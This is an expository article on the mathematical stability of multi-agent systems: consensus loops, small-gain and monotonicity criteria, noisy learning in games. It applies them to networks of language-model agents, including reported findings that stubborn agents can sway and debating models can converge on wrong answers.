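# Stability of multi-agent systems under inconsistent information and rare extreme errors

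## Agents in a feedback loop and what stability means

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers, such as robots, trading programs or AI models that use tools, which share an environment and exchange information. The agents form a closed loop when each one's output changes what the others see and their reactions come back to it as input. Stability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies whether such a loop, after a disturbance, returns to its earlier state, keeps varying within limits or moves further and further away. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov founded it with a thesis in 1892, and engineers began using it widely during the Cold War, for aerospace guidance. Its application to groups of AI agents is newer and difficult, because nobody can write down the equations that a language model follows.

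*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats a group of AI agents as a dynamical system, meaning a set of equations for how variables change over time. If the agents' strategies are fixed, the variables are their actions and the state of the environment. If the agents learn, their strategies are variables too, and the learning algorithm and its settings, such as the learning rate, determine how the strategies change.

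### A loop of three agents

Suppose three programs estimate how many parts a warehouse holds. The true number is 100. Agents 1 and 3 each exchange estimates with agent 2 but not with each other; this pattern of who hears whom is the communication graph. In every round each agent averages the estimates it has, its own included, and then moves a fifth of the way from that average towards its own latest count of the shelves. Write x_i(t) for agent i's estimate in round t, y_i(t) for its count, W_ij for the weight it gives to agent j's estimate (each agent's weights add up to 1) and g for the strength of the correction:

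x_i(t+1) = (1 − g) Σ_j W_ij x_j(t) + g y_i(t)

Stacking the three estimates into one list x(t) gives the compact form

x(t+1) = A x(t) + w(t), with A = (1 − g) W and w(t) = g y(t).

Suppose agents 1 and 3 each give half their weight to themselves and half to agent 2, while agent 2 gives half to itself and a quarter to each of the others. With g = 0.2, the matrix A has rows (0.4, 0.4, 0), (0.2, 0.4, 0.2) and (0, 0.4, 0.4). The list x(t) is the state because, together with future inputs, it determines how the loop develops.

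Engineers call this mixture of averaging and measuring "consensus plus innovations". *Distributed Parameter Estimation in Sensor Networks* (2008) introduced algorithms of this type for sensors that jointly estimate a quantity such as a temperature field, and contrasted them with plain averaging, in which the sensors take in no new observations after the start.

An equilibrium is a state that the loop does not leave by itself, so it satisfies x* = A x* + w for a constant w. If all three agents count 100, the equilibrium is 100 for each of them. If they count 90, 100 and 110, they settle at about 96.7, 100 and 103.3. These values are closer together than the counts but still differ, because the correction keeps pulling each agent back toward its own shelf count. *Joint Estimation and Network Configuration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same behavior for its own estimator.

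The matrix A determines whether the loop returns to equilibrium. The error e(t), which is the state minus x*, follows e(t+1) = A e(t). An eigenvector of A is a pattern of errors that A only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. An error shared by all three agents is multiplied by 0.8 each round. Opposite errors at the two ends are multiplied by 0.4, and a pattern with the outer agents too high and the middle one equally too low disappears after one round. The largest of these factors in absolute value, 0.8, is the spectral radius of A. Because it is below one, every error decays to zero, and a shared error halves about every 3.1 rounds (ln 2 divided by −ln 0.8).

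Setting g to zero leaves pure averaging, x(t+1) = W x(t), a model named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. The spectral radius is now one, because averaging three equal numbers gives back the same number. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) explain in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* that the agents still reach agreement if a path of links leads from every agent to every other and at least one agent keeps some weight on its own view. They agree on a weighted average of their starting opinions, with more weight on central agents. In the warehouse the weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so starting estimates of 90, 100 and 140 end at 107.5. The second-largest eigenvalue, λ₂, determines how fast they agree. Disagreement halves every ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds, which is one round here, since λ₂ is 0.5.

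The loop can be stable even if some agents have no measurement of their own. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) gives the test for averaging with anchors, which are fixed values that agents keep returning towards. The spectral radius is below one exactly when every agent either has an anchor or connects, through some chain of links, to an agent that has one. If agents 1 and 3 lose their shelf counts, the spectral radius rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The loop still recovers, but a disturbance now takes 6.6 rounds to halve. If agent 2 loses its count as well, the loop follows the DeGroot rule, which does not correct an error that all the agents share.

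### Where disturbances enter the equation

Conflicting information enters the loop through w(t). When agents count different numbers, the entries of w differ, which moves the equilibrium but does not change A, so disagreement between measurements cannot by itself make a linear loop like this one unstable. If some estimates arrive d rounds late, however, the equation becomes x(t+1) = A₀ x(t) + A₁ x(t−d) + w(t), and the state must include the old estimates still in transit. The matrix for this longer state has its own spectral radius.

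Changing conditions can affect either y(t) or A. If workers remove parts from the warehouse, y(t) changes and so does the equilibrium. If agents join, leave or change how much they trust one another, A becomes A(t). The error after several rounds then depends on a product of different matrices, and it can grow even if each matrix has a spectral radius below one.

A rare extreme error usually enters through w(t). Suppose agent 1 misreads 100 as 1,000 once. Its estimate jumps to 280, an error of 180, while the others are still correct. One round later the three errors are 72, 36 and 0. After another round they are 43, 29 and 14, so the mistake now affects agent 3, even though agent 3 never hears directly from agent 1. Ten rounds after the jump, all three errors are below 5. Under the DeGroot rule, the same jump would leave every agent's estimate 45 parts too high permanently.

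An extreme error can also occur in A. In one round, an agent might multiply the values it receives instead of averaging them. This is more dangerous than misreading a shelf, because the damage grows with the error already in the loop, while a misread shelf adds the same amount of error regardless of the state.

### Five definitions of stability

Calling a system stable can mean quite different guarantees. In the formulas below, x is the distance from equilibrium in each coordinate, w is the departure of the input from its usual value, and |x| is the largest absolute value among the entries of x.

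| Notion | Question | Disturbance it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability | Does a small push stay small? | A single small displacement |
| Asymptotic stability | Does the loop also come back? | A single displacement, with quiet afterwards |
| Input-to-state stability | How far off can lasting disturbances keep the loop? | Conflicting measurements, drifting conditions, errors with a known maximum |
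| Almost-sure stability | Does practically every single run come back? | Random changes in A, including rare violent ones |
| Mean-square stability | Does the average squared error stay under control? | Random disturbances with finite variance |

A system is **Lyapunov stable** if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |x(0)| < δ implies |x(t)| < ε at all later times. The DeGroot loop is stable in this sense because an average never exceeds the largest number that goes into it. But the loop also never removes the 45 surplus parts, so Lyapunov stability alone is a weak guarantee.

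An equilibrium is **asymptotically stable** if it is Lyapunov stable and there is a δ > 0 such that |x(0)| < δ implies x(t) → 0. For a linear loop with constant A, this is equivalent to A having a spectral radius below one, and the state then converges from any starting point. In the warehouse loop with corrections, for example, every row of A adds up to 0.8, so the largest error shrinks by at least a fifth each round. A quantity that falls along every path in this way is a Lyapunov function, and finding one proves stability without solving the equations. In a nonlinear loop, the state may return only if it starts within a limited region, called the basin of attraction. The exit time is how long random errors take to push the state out of this region.

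**Input-to-state stability.** For every starting state and every bounded disturbance,

|x(t)| ≤ max{β(|x(0)|, t), γ(‖w‖)}

where ‖w‖ is the largest disturbance at any time. The function β grows with the initial error and fades to zero as time passes. The function γ is zero for zero disturbance and increases from there. *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows* (2021) works with this version, while *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) adds the two terms instead of taking the larger; only the constants differ. For the warehouse the sum form is easy to derive. Each round shrinks the old error to 0.8 of its size and adds at most ‖w‖, and 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … equals 5, so |x(t)| ≤ 0.8^t |x(0)| + 5‖w‖. If no count is ever off by more than 10 parts, ‖w‖ is at most 2, and the estimates end up within 10 parts of the truth.

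The weakness of this bound is that it depends on the largest error. One misreading of 1,000 raises ‖w‖ to 180 and the guaranteed bound to 900, even though the loop is back within 5 parts ten rounds after the jump. For a single spike, an analyst can fix this by applying the bound afresh from the round after it. If errors have no maximum size, ‖w‖ is not finite and there is no bound.

Almost-sure stability means that x(t) → 0 with probability one. Mean-square stability means that the expected value of |x(t)|² tends to zero or, if fresh noise keeps arriving, stays below some finite limit. A system can be almost-surely stable while its expected squared error grows without limit. For example, an agent might halve its error with probability 0.9 in each round and, with probability 0.1, misapply the correction and quadruple the error. A typical run of 20 rounds contains eighteen halvings and two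 quadruplings, which leaves 0.006% of the original error, and practically every run eventually goes to zero. However, the expected squared error is multiplied each round by 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 16 = 1.825. After 20 rounds it is about 168,000 times its starting value, because rare runs with many quadruplings dominate the average.

*Long-Time Stability Analysis for Stochastic Evolution Equations with Multiplicative Noise* (2026) proves that, for a class of continuous-time equations, exponential decay of an average of this kind implies almost-sure decay. The converse fails, for the reason in the example. The choice between the two notions depends on how much harm an error does. Almost-sure stability puts no limit on how bad a run gets before it recovers, so it gives little assurance where a single large excursion does permanent harm.

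For linear loops with random matrices there is an exact test of mean-square stability. Write the matrix as A₀ plus a sum of terms A_i ξ_i, where the ξ_i are uncorrelated random numbers with mean zero and variances v_i, drawn afresh each round. *Equivalent Stability Notions, Lyapunov Inequality, and Its Application in Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2019) gives the condition that some positive definite matrix P must satisfy

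P − A₀ᵀ P A₀ − Σ v_i A_iᵀ P A_i > 0.

For a single agent, this condition requires the square of the mean factor plus the variance to be less than one. The quadrupling agent has a mean factor of 0.85 and a variance of 1.1025, so it fails, because 0.7225 + 1.1025 is again 1.825. It would pass a test based only on the spectral radius of the average factor, because 0.85 is less than one.

### Light and heavy tails

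How much this helps against extreme errors depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A distribution has a light tail if the probability of an error above x falls at least exponentially in x, as it does for the normal distribution. It has a heavy tail if that probability falls only as a power of x, x^(−α), where α is the tail index. Doubling x then divides the probability by 2^α, however large x already is.

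If errors are normal with standard deviation 1, the probability of an error above 10 is less than one in 10²². If they follow a power law with index 1.5 that starts at 1, the probability is 3.2%, and an error above 100 still has a probability of one in a thousand. Over 10,000 rounds, the agents should expect about one error above 3.9 in the normal case and about one above roughly 460 in the power-law case. A test of a few hundred rounds therefore gives a fair idea of the worst normal error but almost no idea of the worst power-law error.

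The tail index also determines which definitions of stability are usable. The variance is finite only if α exceeds 2, and the mean only if α exceeds 1. With α = 1.5, the mean-square error of the warehouse loop is infinite from the first round onwards, although its spectral radius is still 0.8 and the effect of each error fades as fast as before. Mean-square stability is then unsuitable, and stability has to be judged by how single runs behave. *Almost sure exponential stability of multi-dimensional stochastic systems* (2026) does this for systems under symmetric α-stable noise, a standard model of heavy-tailed disturbance whose variance is infinite whenever α is below 2.

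### A stable loop can be wrong

None of the five definitions refers to the true number of parts. In the equation, that number affects only w, through the measurements, while the spectral radius depends only on A. If every shelf count is 30 too high, the agents settle at 130 instead of 100, and the system is just as stable.

If agent 1 becomes stubborn, ignoring the others and repeating 400 forever, while agents 2 and 3 keep counting correctly, those two end up at about 229 and 186. The first row of A is now zero, which lowers the spectral radius from 0.8 to 0.68, so by that measure the corrupted loop is more stable than the healthy one.

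In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in groups of language-model agents. They used the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which has the same form as the warehouse loop but with a fixed prior belief in place of the shelf count. The model closely fitted the agents' opinions across several model families, and a single stubborn and persuasive agent could take over the outcome. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) shows that this model is asymptotically stable when the spectral radius is below one. Stability doesn't prevent the takeover, because the group still converges to the outcome the stubborn agent pulls it toward.

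Groups of language models can drift away from the average of their starting opinions even without an attacker. Yazici and colleagues had 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. Disagreement shrank exponentially, at about the rate predicted from λ₂. But DeGroot's weighted average of the starting opinions correctly predicted whether the final opinion would be "for", "neutral" or "against" 32% of the time, no better than guessing. The groups drifted towards the model's own leaning on each topic, against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism.

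Those topics have no correct answer. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) used claims that do, and measured in 73,080 exchanges how eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters revise a stated probability after hearing a peer. If agents average their opinions, the gap between the highest and lowest can never widen, which makes it a Lyapunov function for agreement. But depending on the model, 22% to 68% of updates fell outside the range of the two opinions involved, which averaging does not allow. Each exchange also shifted the average belief slightly, and these shifts add up. A shift of 0.02 per round takes a group from 0.3 to complete certainty in 35 rounds, whether or not the claim is true. In simulations of 10,000 agents that used the measured update rules, populations of four of the eight models came to believe false claims. The same happened in real groups of twelve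 agents for two of those models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, which finished with average beliefs of 0.73 and 0.79 in false claims.

Dhayalkar concludes that the classical theory fails for language models, while Abedini and colleagues conclude that a closely related theory fits them well. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an agent with a strong prior can leave the range of opinions it hears by moving towards that prior, which the Friedkin–Johnsen model allows. When Dhayalkar counted only escapes that ran against the model's drift, the share fell to between 4% and 13% for seven of the eight models. Strong priors therefore probably explain much, but not all, of the classical theory's poor fit. The models tested are also small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones may drift differently.

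Stronger models can also go wrong together when they debate. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated multiple-choice exam questions over four rounds. Of the cases in which the models disagreed at first, 23.9% ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. Social framing also affects the outcome. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), more positive relations between the agents raised the corresponding share from 11.2% to 32.0%. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) proposes that each agent has a slight bias and tends to conform, and that these two effects keep the group stuck in a biased consensus when there is little randomness in the agents' answers. Mixing different kinds of agents weakened this effect.

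Agreement in such a group is therefore a poor signal to stop and act. Wang and colleagues instead used the agents' stated probabilities to compute a calibrated set of answers that were still plausible. In 81.9% of the wrong-consensus cases, the set did not narrow to a single answer, which would have sent the question to a human. Simple cut-offs on the group's confidence caught about as many of these cases, so most of the benefit seems to come from looking at the probabilities at all.

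### Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

Two pricing programs can each be stable alone but unstable together. Suppose each program halves its own deviation from its normal price every round, then adds 0.6 times the other's deviation. A tester who holds one price at its normal level and nudges the other will see the nudge halve every round and conclude that the program is stable. When the two are connected, their deviations evolve according to a matrix with rows (0.5, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.5), whose spectral radius is 1.1. A deviation shared by both programs therefore grows by 10% per round and doubles in about seven rounds. For agents that respond to one another nonlinearly, small-gain conditions and strong monotonicity replace the spectral radius as tests of stability.

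Learning can also make a group of agents unstable. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, a standard method by which an agent learns from experience what each action is worth. A single Q-learner converges to the best policy under modest conditions, but several with partly conflicting goals can keep reacting to one another in cycles and never settle. Hammond and colleagues also cite the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. Researchers later concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms did not start the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. Yet Hammond and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers still build and test AI systems in isolation.

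The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, addresses this complaint. Its companion report on AI agents lists multi-agent stability among ten principles of risk management and defines it as resilience against failures that come from interaction between agents: poor coordination, feedback loops, and cascades in which one agent's error spreads to others. Safeguards for single agents cannot fully cover these failures, so the report advises developers to work out in advance how errors travel, accumulate and coincide across shared components. It also advises deployers to test for behaviour that emerges between agents, even when every agent has passed its own evaluation. Such a test is easy to run on the two pricing programs. If a tester nudges one price and leaves both programs running, after ten rounds both prices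 will be off by 1.3 times the original nudge.

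## Criteria for agents that react to one another

The spectral radius of the two pricing programs was calculated from their exact update rules. Nobody can write down such rules for most learning agents, but a designer may still know an upper limit on how strongly each agent reacts to the others. The small-gain theorem, which the engineer George Zames proved in 1966, can establish stability from these limits alone.

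### Multiplying reactions around the loop

An agent's gain with respect to a neighbour is the largest factor by which it passes on the neighbour's deviation. If one pricing program's price stays one unit too high, the other program's deviation d settles where d = 0.5d + 0.6, which gives d = 1.2. Each program's gain is therefore 1.2, and a deviation that travels once around the loop can come back 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times as large.

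The theorem, in the version that appears in *Stabilization Learning* (2026), guarantees that a loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains is strictly less than one. To see why, give agent 1 a gain of 0.8 with respect to agent 2, and agent 2 a gain of 0.9 with respect to agent 1. Add a lasting disturbance that on its own would keep agent 1 one unit away from equilibrium. If s₁ and s₂ are the largest deviations in the long run, then

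s₁ ≤ 0.8 s₂ + 1 and s₂ ≤ 0.9 s₁.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives s₁ ≤ 0.72 s₁ + 1, so s₁ is at most 1/0.28, or about 3.6, and s₂ is at most about 3.2. If the product of the gains is one or more, the same algebra gives no upper bound on s₁.

Some loops reach this bound. In one example, each agent halves its own deviation every round, while agent 1 adds 0.4 times agent 2's deviation and agent 2 adds 0.45 times agent 1's. Their gains are 0.8 and 0.9, and a constant disturbance of the assumed size drives their deviations to the bound, 3.6 and 3.2. A one-time disturbance has a much smaller effect. If it moves agent 1 by one unit, agent 1's deviation never exceeds one unit and agent 2's never exceeds 0.45.

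If agent 2 now reacts with 0.7 times agent 1's deviation, its gain rises from 0.9 to 1.4. The product of the two gains is then 1.12, so the small-gain test fails. If agent 2 adds this reaction, the loop has a spectral radius of 1.03 and errors grow by about 3% per round. If agent 2 subtracts it, the spectral radius is 0.73 and errors die out quickly. The gains are 0.8 and 1.4 in both cases because a gain measures only the size of a reaction, not its direction, so a failed small-gain test doesn't show whether the loop is stable.

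### From two agents to a network

For a larger group, the gains form a matrix Γ, where γ_ij is agent i's gain with respect to agent j and the diagonal entries are zero. *Small gain theorems for large scale systems and construction of ISS Lyapunov functions* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2009) proves a general theorem for such networks. If each agent is input-to-state stable when the others are treated as outside inputs, and if the gains are constant factors whose effects add up, the network is input-to-state stable whenever the spectral radius of Γ is below one. No pattern of errors can then sustain itself, because whatever sizes the errors have, at least one agent's error is larger than the others' errors can maintain.

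With two agents, the spectral radius of Γ is the square root of the product of their gains. It is about 0.85 for gains of 0.8 and 0.9, and about 1.06 for gains of 0.8 and 1.4. The spectral radius does not measure how fast the loop recovers. In the concrete version of the 0.8–0.9 loop, errors shrink to 0.92 of their size each round, because each agent also carries over half of its previous error.

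The proof is constructive. It takes a Lyapunov function V_i for each agent and combines them into one for the whole network,

V(x) = max over i of V_i(x_i) / s_i,

where s is a list of positive weights, in the linear case an eigenvector of Γ. For the 0.8–0.9 loop this is the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|/1.06, and it falls by 8% every round. An analyst can thus study each agent separately, which is much easier than finding a Lyapunov function for the whole group at once.

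In a one-way chain, where each agent hears only its predecessor, the spectral radius of Γ is zero, so the chain is stable however large the gains are. It can still amplify an error. With five agents and a gain of 3 on each link, an error of 1 at the start can grow to 81 by the end. When the network has feedback, the number of links also affects stability. If 50 agents form a ring and each reacts to its two neighbours with the same gain, the test is met for any gain below 0.5. If every agent reacts to all 49 others, the limit falls to about 0.02.

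That limit depends on how an agent combines its inputs. Dashkovskiy and colleagues also treat agents that respond only to their largest input, not to the sum. A system of such agents is stable if the product of gains around every closed cycle is below one, so all 50 agents could respond to one another with any gain below one. But this rule makes poor use of 49 reports and gives an extreme error full weight.

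The gains γ₁₂ and γ₂₁ can also be functions of the size of the incoming error, in which case the condition for two agents becomes γ₁₂(γ₂₁(s)) < s for every error size s > 0. If agent 2's reaction is capped at 7 units in the failing pair, whose gains are 0.8 and 1.4, a deviation comes back as at most 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 units. Deviations larger than 5.6 units therefore shrink, while smaller ones may still grow. The deviations might never die out, but they stay bounded. Capping reactions is therefore an easy way to protect against extreme errors, even when full stability can't be achieved.

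### Strong monotonicity

Unlike the small-gain test, the strong monotonicity condition takes into account that competing agents often react in opposite directions. It applies to games in which each agent chooses one or more numbers and gradually adjusts them to raise its own payoff.

As an example, one program hides at position x₁ on a line and another searches at position x₂, with zero at the centre. Their payoffs are

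u₁ = −x₁²/2 − 2x₁x₂ and u₂ = −x₂²/2 + 2x₁x₂.

The hider, at position x₁, and the searcher, at position x₂, each incur a penalty for leaving the centre. The hider gains by being on the opposite side from the searcher, and the searcher gains by being on the same side as the hider. A gradient learner moves in the direction that raises its own payoff. The two directions together are v(x) = (−x₁ − 2x₂, −x₂ + 2x₁). The point (0, 0) is a Nash equilibrium because neither program can gain by moving alone.

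Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty*, call a game strongly monotone if there is a μ > 0 such that, for any two joint actions x and x′,

⟨v(x′) − v(x), x′ − x⟩ ≤ −μ ‖x′ − x‖².

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. ‖·‖ is straight-line distance. In the hiding game, the two terms with the factor 2 cancel, leaving −‖x′ − x‖², so μ = 1.

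Suppose the agents update by x(t+1) = x(t) + η v(x(t)), where η is the learning rate. Start the same agents from two different points and let D(t) be the squared distance between the two runs. Expanding the square gives

D(t+1) = D(t) + 2η ⟨v(x′) − v(x), x′ − x⟩ + η² ‖v(x′) − v(x)‖².

Strong monotonicity makes the middle term at most −2ημ D(t). If v also changes by at most L units per unit of distance, the last term is at most η²L² D(t). Together,

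D(t+1) ≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²L²) D(t).

The factor in brackets is below one if η < 2μ/L². The second run stays at the equilibrium if it starts there, so the first run must converge to the equilibrium under this condition.

In the hiding game L² is 5, so the learning rate η has to be below 0.4. At η = 0.2 the squared distance falls by 20% each round, and the distance itself halves about every six rounds. At η = 0.5 the squared distance grows by 25% each round. The game's strong monotonicity does not make the agents converge at this higher rate, because each overshoots before it can see the other's response.

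The small-gain test fails here at any learning rate. If the searcher stays one unit to the right, the hider settles two units to the left, so each gain is 2 and their product is 4. In other games, only the small-gain test succeeds. For example, when v(x) = (−x₁ + 3x₂, −x₂ + 0.1x₁), the product of gains is 0.3, but for two joint actions that differ by (1, 1) the inner product is +1.1, which violates monotonicity. Measuring the second agent's actions in different units removes the violation, as does using a weighted variant of the condition, which Lotidis and colleagues mention. Both tests are therefore worth trying, with more than one choice of units.

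### Contraction and stored energy

An update rule F is a contraction if it brings any two states closer by a fixed factor, ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ c ‖x′ − x‖ with c < 1. The inequality for D(t) shows that gradient learning in a strongly monotone game is a contraction when the steps are small. Small gains between linear agents also produce a contraction, but with distance measured by the largest weighted deviation V(x) above. Contraction therefore covers both tests, and it applies to agents that do not maximise any payoff.

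The warehouse bound on lasting disturbances holds for every contraction. If each round adds an error of at most w, the distance from equilibrium ends up no larger than w/(1 − c). For the hiding game at η = 0.2, c is about 0.89 and the bound is about 9.5w. Contraction is also a demanding condition, because two equilibria stay fixed and so can't move towards each other. A group with several acceptable conventions, such as driving on the left or on the right, therefore can't satisfy it everywhere.

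Dissipativity describes agents through something like energy. An agent with input u and output y is dissipative if it has a nonnegative storage function S that rises by no more than a specified supply, which depends on u and y. An agent with the supply g²|u|² − |y|² has gain g, and one with the supply u·y is passive, meaning that it can store or lose what its input supplies but cannot generate more. If two passive agents each take the other's output as input, with the sign reversed in one direction, their supplies cancel and their total storage cannot grow, however large their gains.

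In continuous time the hiding game is such a loop. Let S₁ = x₁²/2 and S₂ = x₂²/2. The mutual influence adds −2x₁x₂ to the rate of change of S₁ and +2x₁x₂ to that of S₂. These terms cancel in the sum, and the penalty for leaving the centre reduces S₁ + S₂ at the rate x₁² + x₂². With discrete steps the terms no longer cancel exactly, which also explains why the learning rate must be small. A delay in the reaction has a similar effect.

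| Criterion | What one must know about the agents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Small gain | An upper limit on each agent's reaction to each neighbour | Ignores reactions that cancel |
| Strong monotonicity | How each payoff gradient changes with everyone's actions, plus the learning rule and rate | Assumes that agents follow those gradients |
| Contraction | How the joint update responds to small changes at every state, and a suitable distance | Rules out more than one equilibrium |
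| Passivity | A storage function for each agent and the direction of every influence | Sensitive to delay |

The small-gain condition requires the least knowledge. Strong monotonicity requires more, including knowing that the payoffs in the analysis are the ones the agents actually pursue. Agents that work from different models of the game need another stability criterion.

### Learning with persistent noise

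So far each agent has observed its payoff gradient exactly. Lotidis and colleagues studied what happens when random errors keep disturbing these observations, starting with two small games. In the bilinear game, u₁ = −x₁x₂ and u₂ = x₁x₂, so v(x) = (−x₂, x₁). This is the hiding game with a weaker pull and no cost for leaving the centre. In the quadratic game, each player loses by leaving the centre, and v(x) = (−x₁, −x₂). Without noise, learners in the bilinear game circle the equilibrium at a constant distance, while those in the quadratic game approach it exponentially.

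The noisy version in continuous time is dX = v(X) dt + σ dW, where W is Brownian motion, the limit of very many small independent shocks, and σ is their strength. With two players, the mean squared distance from equilibrium changes at the rate

2 E⟨X, v(X)⟩ + 2σ².

In the bilinear game, the first term is zero because v is always perpendicular to X. The mean squared distance therefore grows without limit, by 2σ² per unit of time. With σ = 0.1, it rises by 2 over 100 units of time. In the quadratic game, the first term is −2 E‖X‖², and the two terms balance when the mean squared distance equals σ².

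The two games also differ in how long the players take to approach equilibrium. In the bilinear game, the expected time to get closer by any given amount is infinite. In the quadratic game, players who start at distance ‖x₀‖ from equilibrium come within distance r > σ of it after an expected time of at most (‖x₀‖² − r²) / (2(r² − σ²)). If σ = 1, ‖x₀‖ = 10 and r = 2, this bound is 16 units of time.

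The general result covers follow-the-regularized-leader methods, in which each agent adds up its past payoff gradients and chooses the action that best fits the total, minus a penalty that keeps its choices from changing abruptly. A game is null-monotone if the inner product in the definition is always zero, as in the bilinear game. If such a game has an equilibrium away from the edges of the action space and noise acts in every direction, the agents take finite expected time to move a little further from the equilibrium but infinite expected time to move the same amount closer. Their behaviour never settles into a stable long-run distribution.

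In strongly monotone games the agents do not converge either, but they keep returning to the neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The size of this neighbourhood is set by a radius r_σ, which is proportional to the noise and inversely proportional to √μ. For any distance r larger than r_σ, the agents spend at least a fraction 1 − r_σ²/r² of the time within r of the equilibrium in the long run. They therefore spend at least 75% of the time within twice the radius and 99% within ten times the radius. This version of the guarantee also requires an equilibrium away from the edges.

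When agents learn in discrete rounds at a constant rate η, the corresponding radius is proportional to √η. Lower rates keep the agents closer to equilibrium but make them return to it more slowly. In the hiding game, with independent gradient errors of mean square σ², a rate of 0.2 leaves a mean squared distance from equilibrium of 0.2σ². A rate of 0.02 reduces this to about 0.01σ², but halving a large deviation then takes about 36 rounds instead of six. In strongly monotone games, a rate that falls towards zero can eliminate the fluctuation, but the agents eventually learn too slowly to react quickly to any later change.

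These results require noise with finite variance, and Brownian motion has no jumps. When the noise has heavier tails, a single run can still recover, as in the warehouse. In the hiding game at η = 0.2, one gradient error of 1,000 moves a program 200 units, and the pair returns to within one unit after 48 rounds if the payoff formula still holds that far out. This assumption is weak, because designers can rarely confirm a formula at distances no agent has reached.

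*The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) shows that when agents choose among a few fixed actions, noisy learners of the same family come arbitrarily close to a pure strategy, one that always picks the same action, in finite time. This happens in every game and at every noise level. If the learners converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. Inspectors and smugglers who should both randomise between two routes would therefore tend to spend long spells on one route, which an opponent can exploit. In zero-sum games whose equilibrium mixes all actions, the learners drift away from it, much as in the bilinear case. Noise can thus keep learning agents from settling on an equilibrium that depends on precise randomisation, even if the noiseless theory predicts stability.

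### Thresholds for learners that explore

Deliberate exploration can supply the strong monotonicity that a game lacks. In Q-learning, each agent gives every action a score Q, which is a running average of the rewards that the action would have earned in recent rounds. The agent then picks an action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is its exploration rate. The choice is almost uniformly random when T is very high, and the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest score when T is near zero. The resting points of Q-learning are quantal response equilibria, in which every agent favours better actions but doesn't always choose them.

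Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, use the fact that such a point is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a modified game, in which each agent receives a bonus of T times the entropy, or randomness, of its strategy. This bonus contributes at least T to the constant μ. The links between agents can work against it, and the threshold states how much exploration is enough to win. For agents that play a separate two-player game with each neighbour, learning converges to a unique equilibrium if every agent satisfies

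T > ½ σ_I ‖G‖.

Here σ_I measures how far the interests of linked agents coincide. It is the largest norm, over all links, of the sum of one agent's payoff table and the transpose of the other's. G is the network matrix, with a 1 for each linked pair, and ‖G‖ is the largest number of neighbours of any agent. If all links carry the same game, the spectral radius of G, which is never larger than ‖G‖, can replace ‖G‖.

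In zero-sum links one agent's gain is the other's loss, so σ_I is zero and any positive amount of exploration is enough. If linked agents instead each earn 1 when they choose the same of two actions and 0 otherwise, σ_I is 2 and T must exceed ‖G‖. This threshold is 2 in a ring of any size and 49 among 50 fully connected agents. In a star with one agent at the centre and 49 around it, the threshold is 49 using the neighbour count and 7 using the spectral radius.

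Meeting this condition requires a lot of random behaviour. At T = 2, an agent in the ring whose two neighbours have both settled on an action still picks the other action 27% of the time. The condition is also stricter than necessary, since a direct calculation for this ring shows that there is a single equilibrium whenever T exceeds 1. Below that, the agents still settle on one of several conventions, depending on the starting point.

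*Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024) locates the boundary between stable and unstable learning by averaging over randomly drawn competitive games with very many actions, in networks where all agents have the same number of neighbours. The boundary depends on the number of neighbours, the exploration rate and how competitive the games are, but not on the total number of agents. In simulations of 50 agents playing a variant of rock-paper-scissors, an exploration rate of about 0.3 was enough for convergence in a ring, while fully connected agents needed a much higher rate. In simulated games with a finite number of actions, the boundary followed the prediction but lay at somewhat higher exploration rates, partly because the simulations counted slow convergence as failure.

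Later work removes the need for a regular network. *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) draws links at random and derives conditions under which learning converges with high probability as the group grows. Its general threshold for a fixed network is twice as conservative as the 2024 one. For random networks, the conditions depend on the expected number of neighbours, and in the paper's experiments 200 sparsely linked agents converged at low exploration rates. In earlier simulations by other researchers, where every agent interacted with every other, learning failed to converge with as few as five agents.

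Together with the small-gain limits for rings and full networks, this is good evidence that a designer should worry about how many others each agent reacts to before the total number of agents. However, the evidence comes from agents with small payoff tables and a fixed network. Outside the safe region, learning can be chaotic. Cheung and Tao (2020), in *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions*, identified a family of two-player games in which a standard learning rule is chaotic from almost every starting point. A randomly drawn game has a positive probability of belonging to this family.

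### Certificates learned by neural networks

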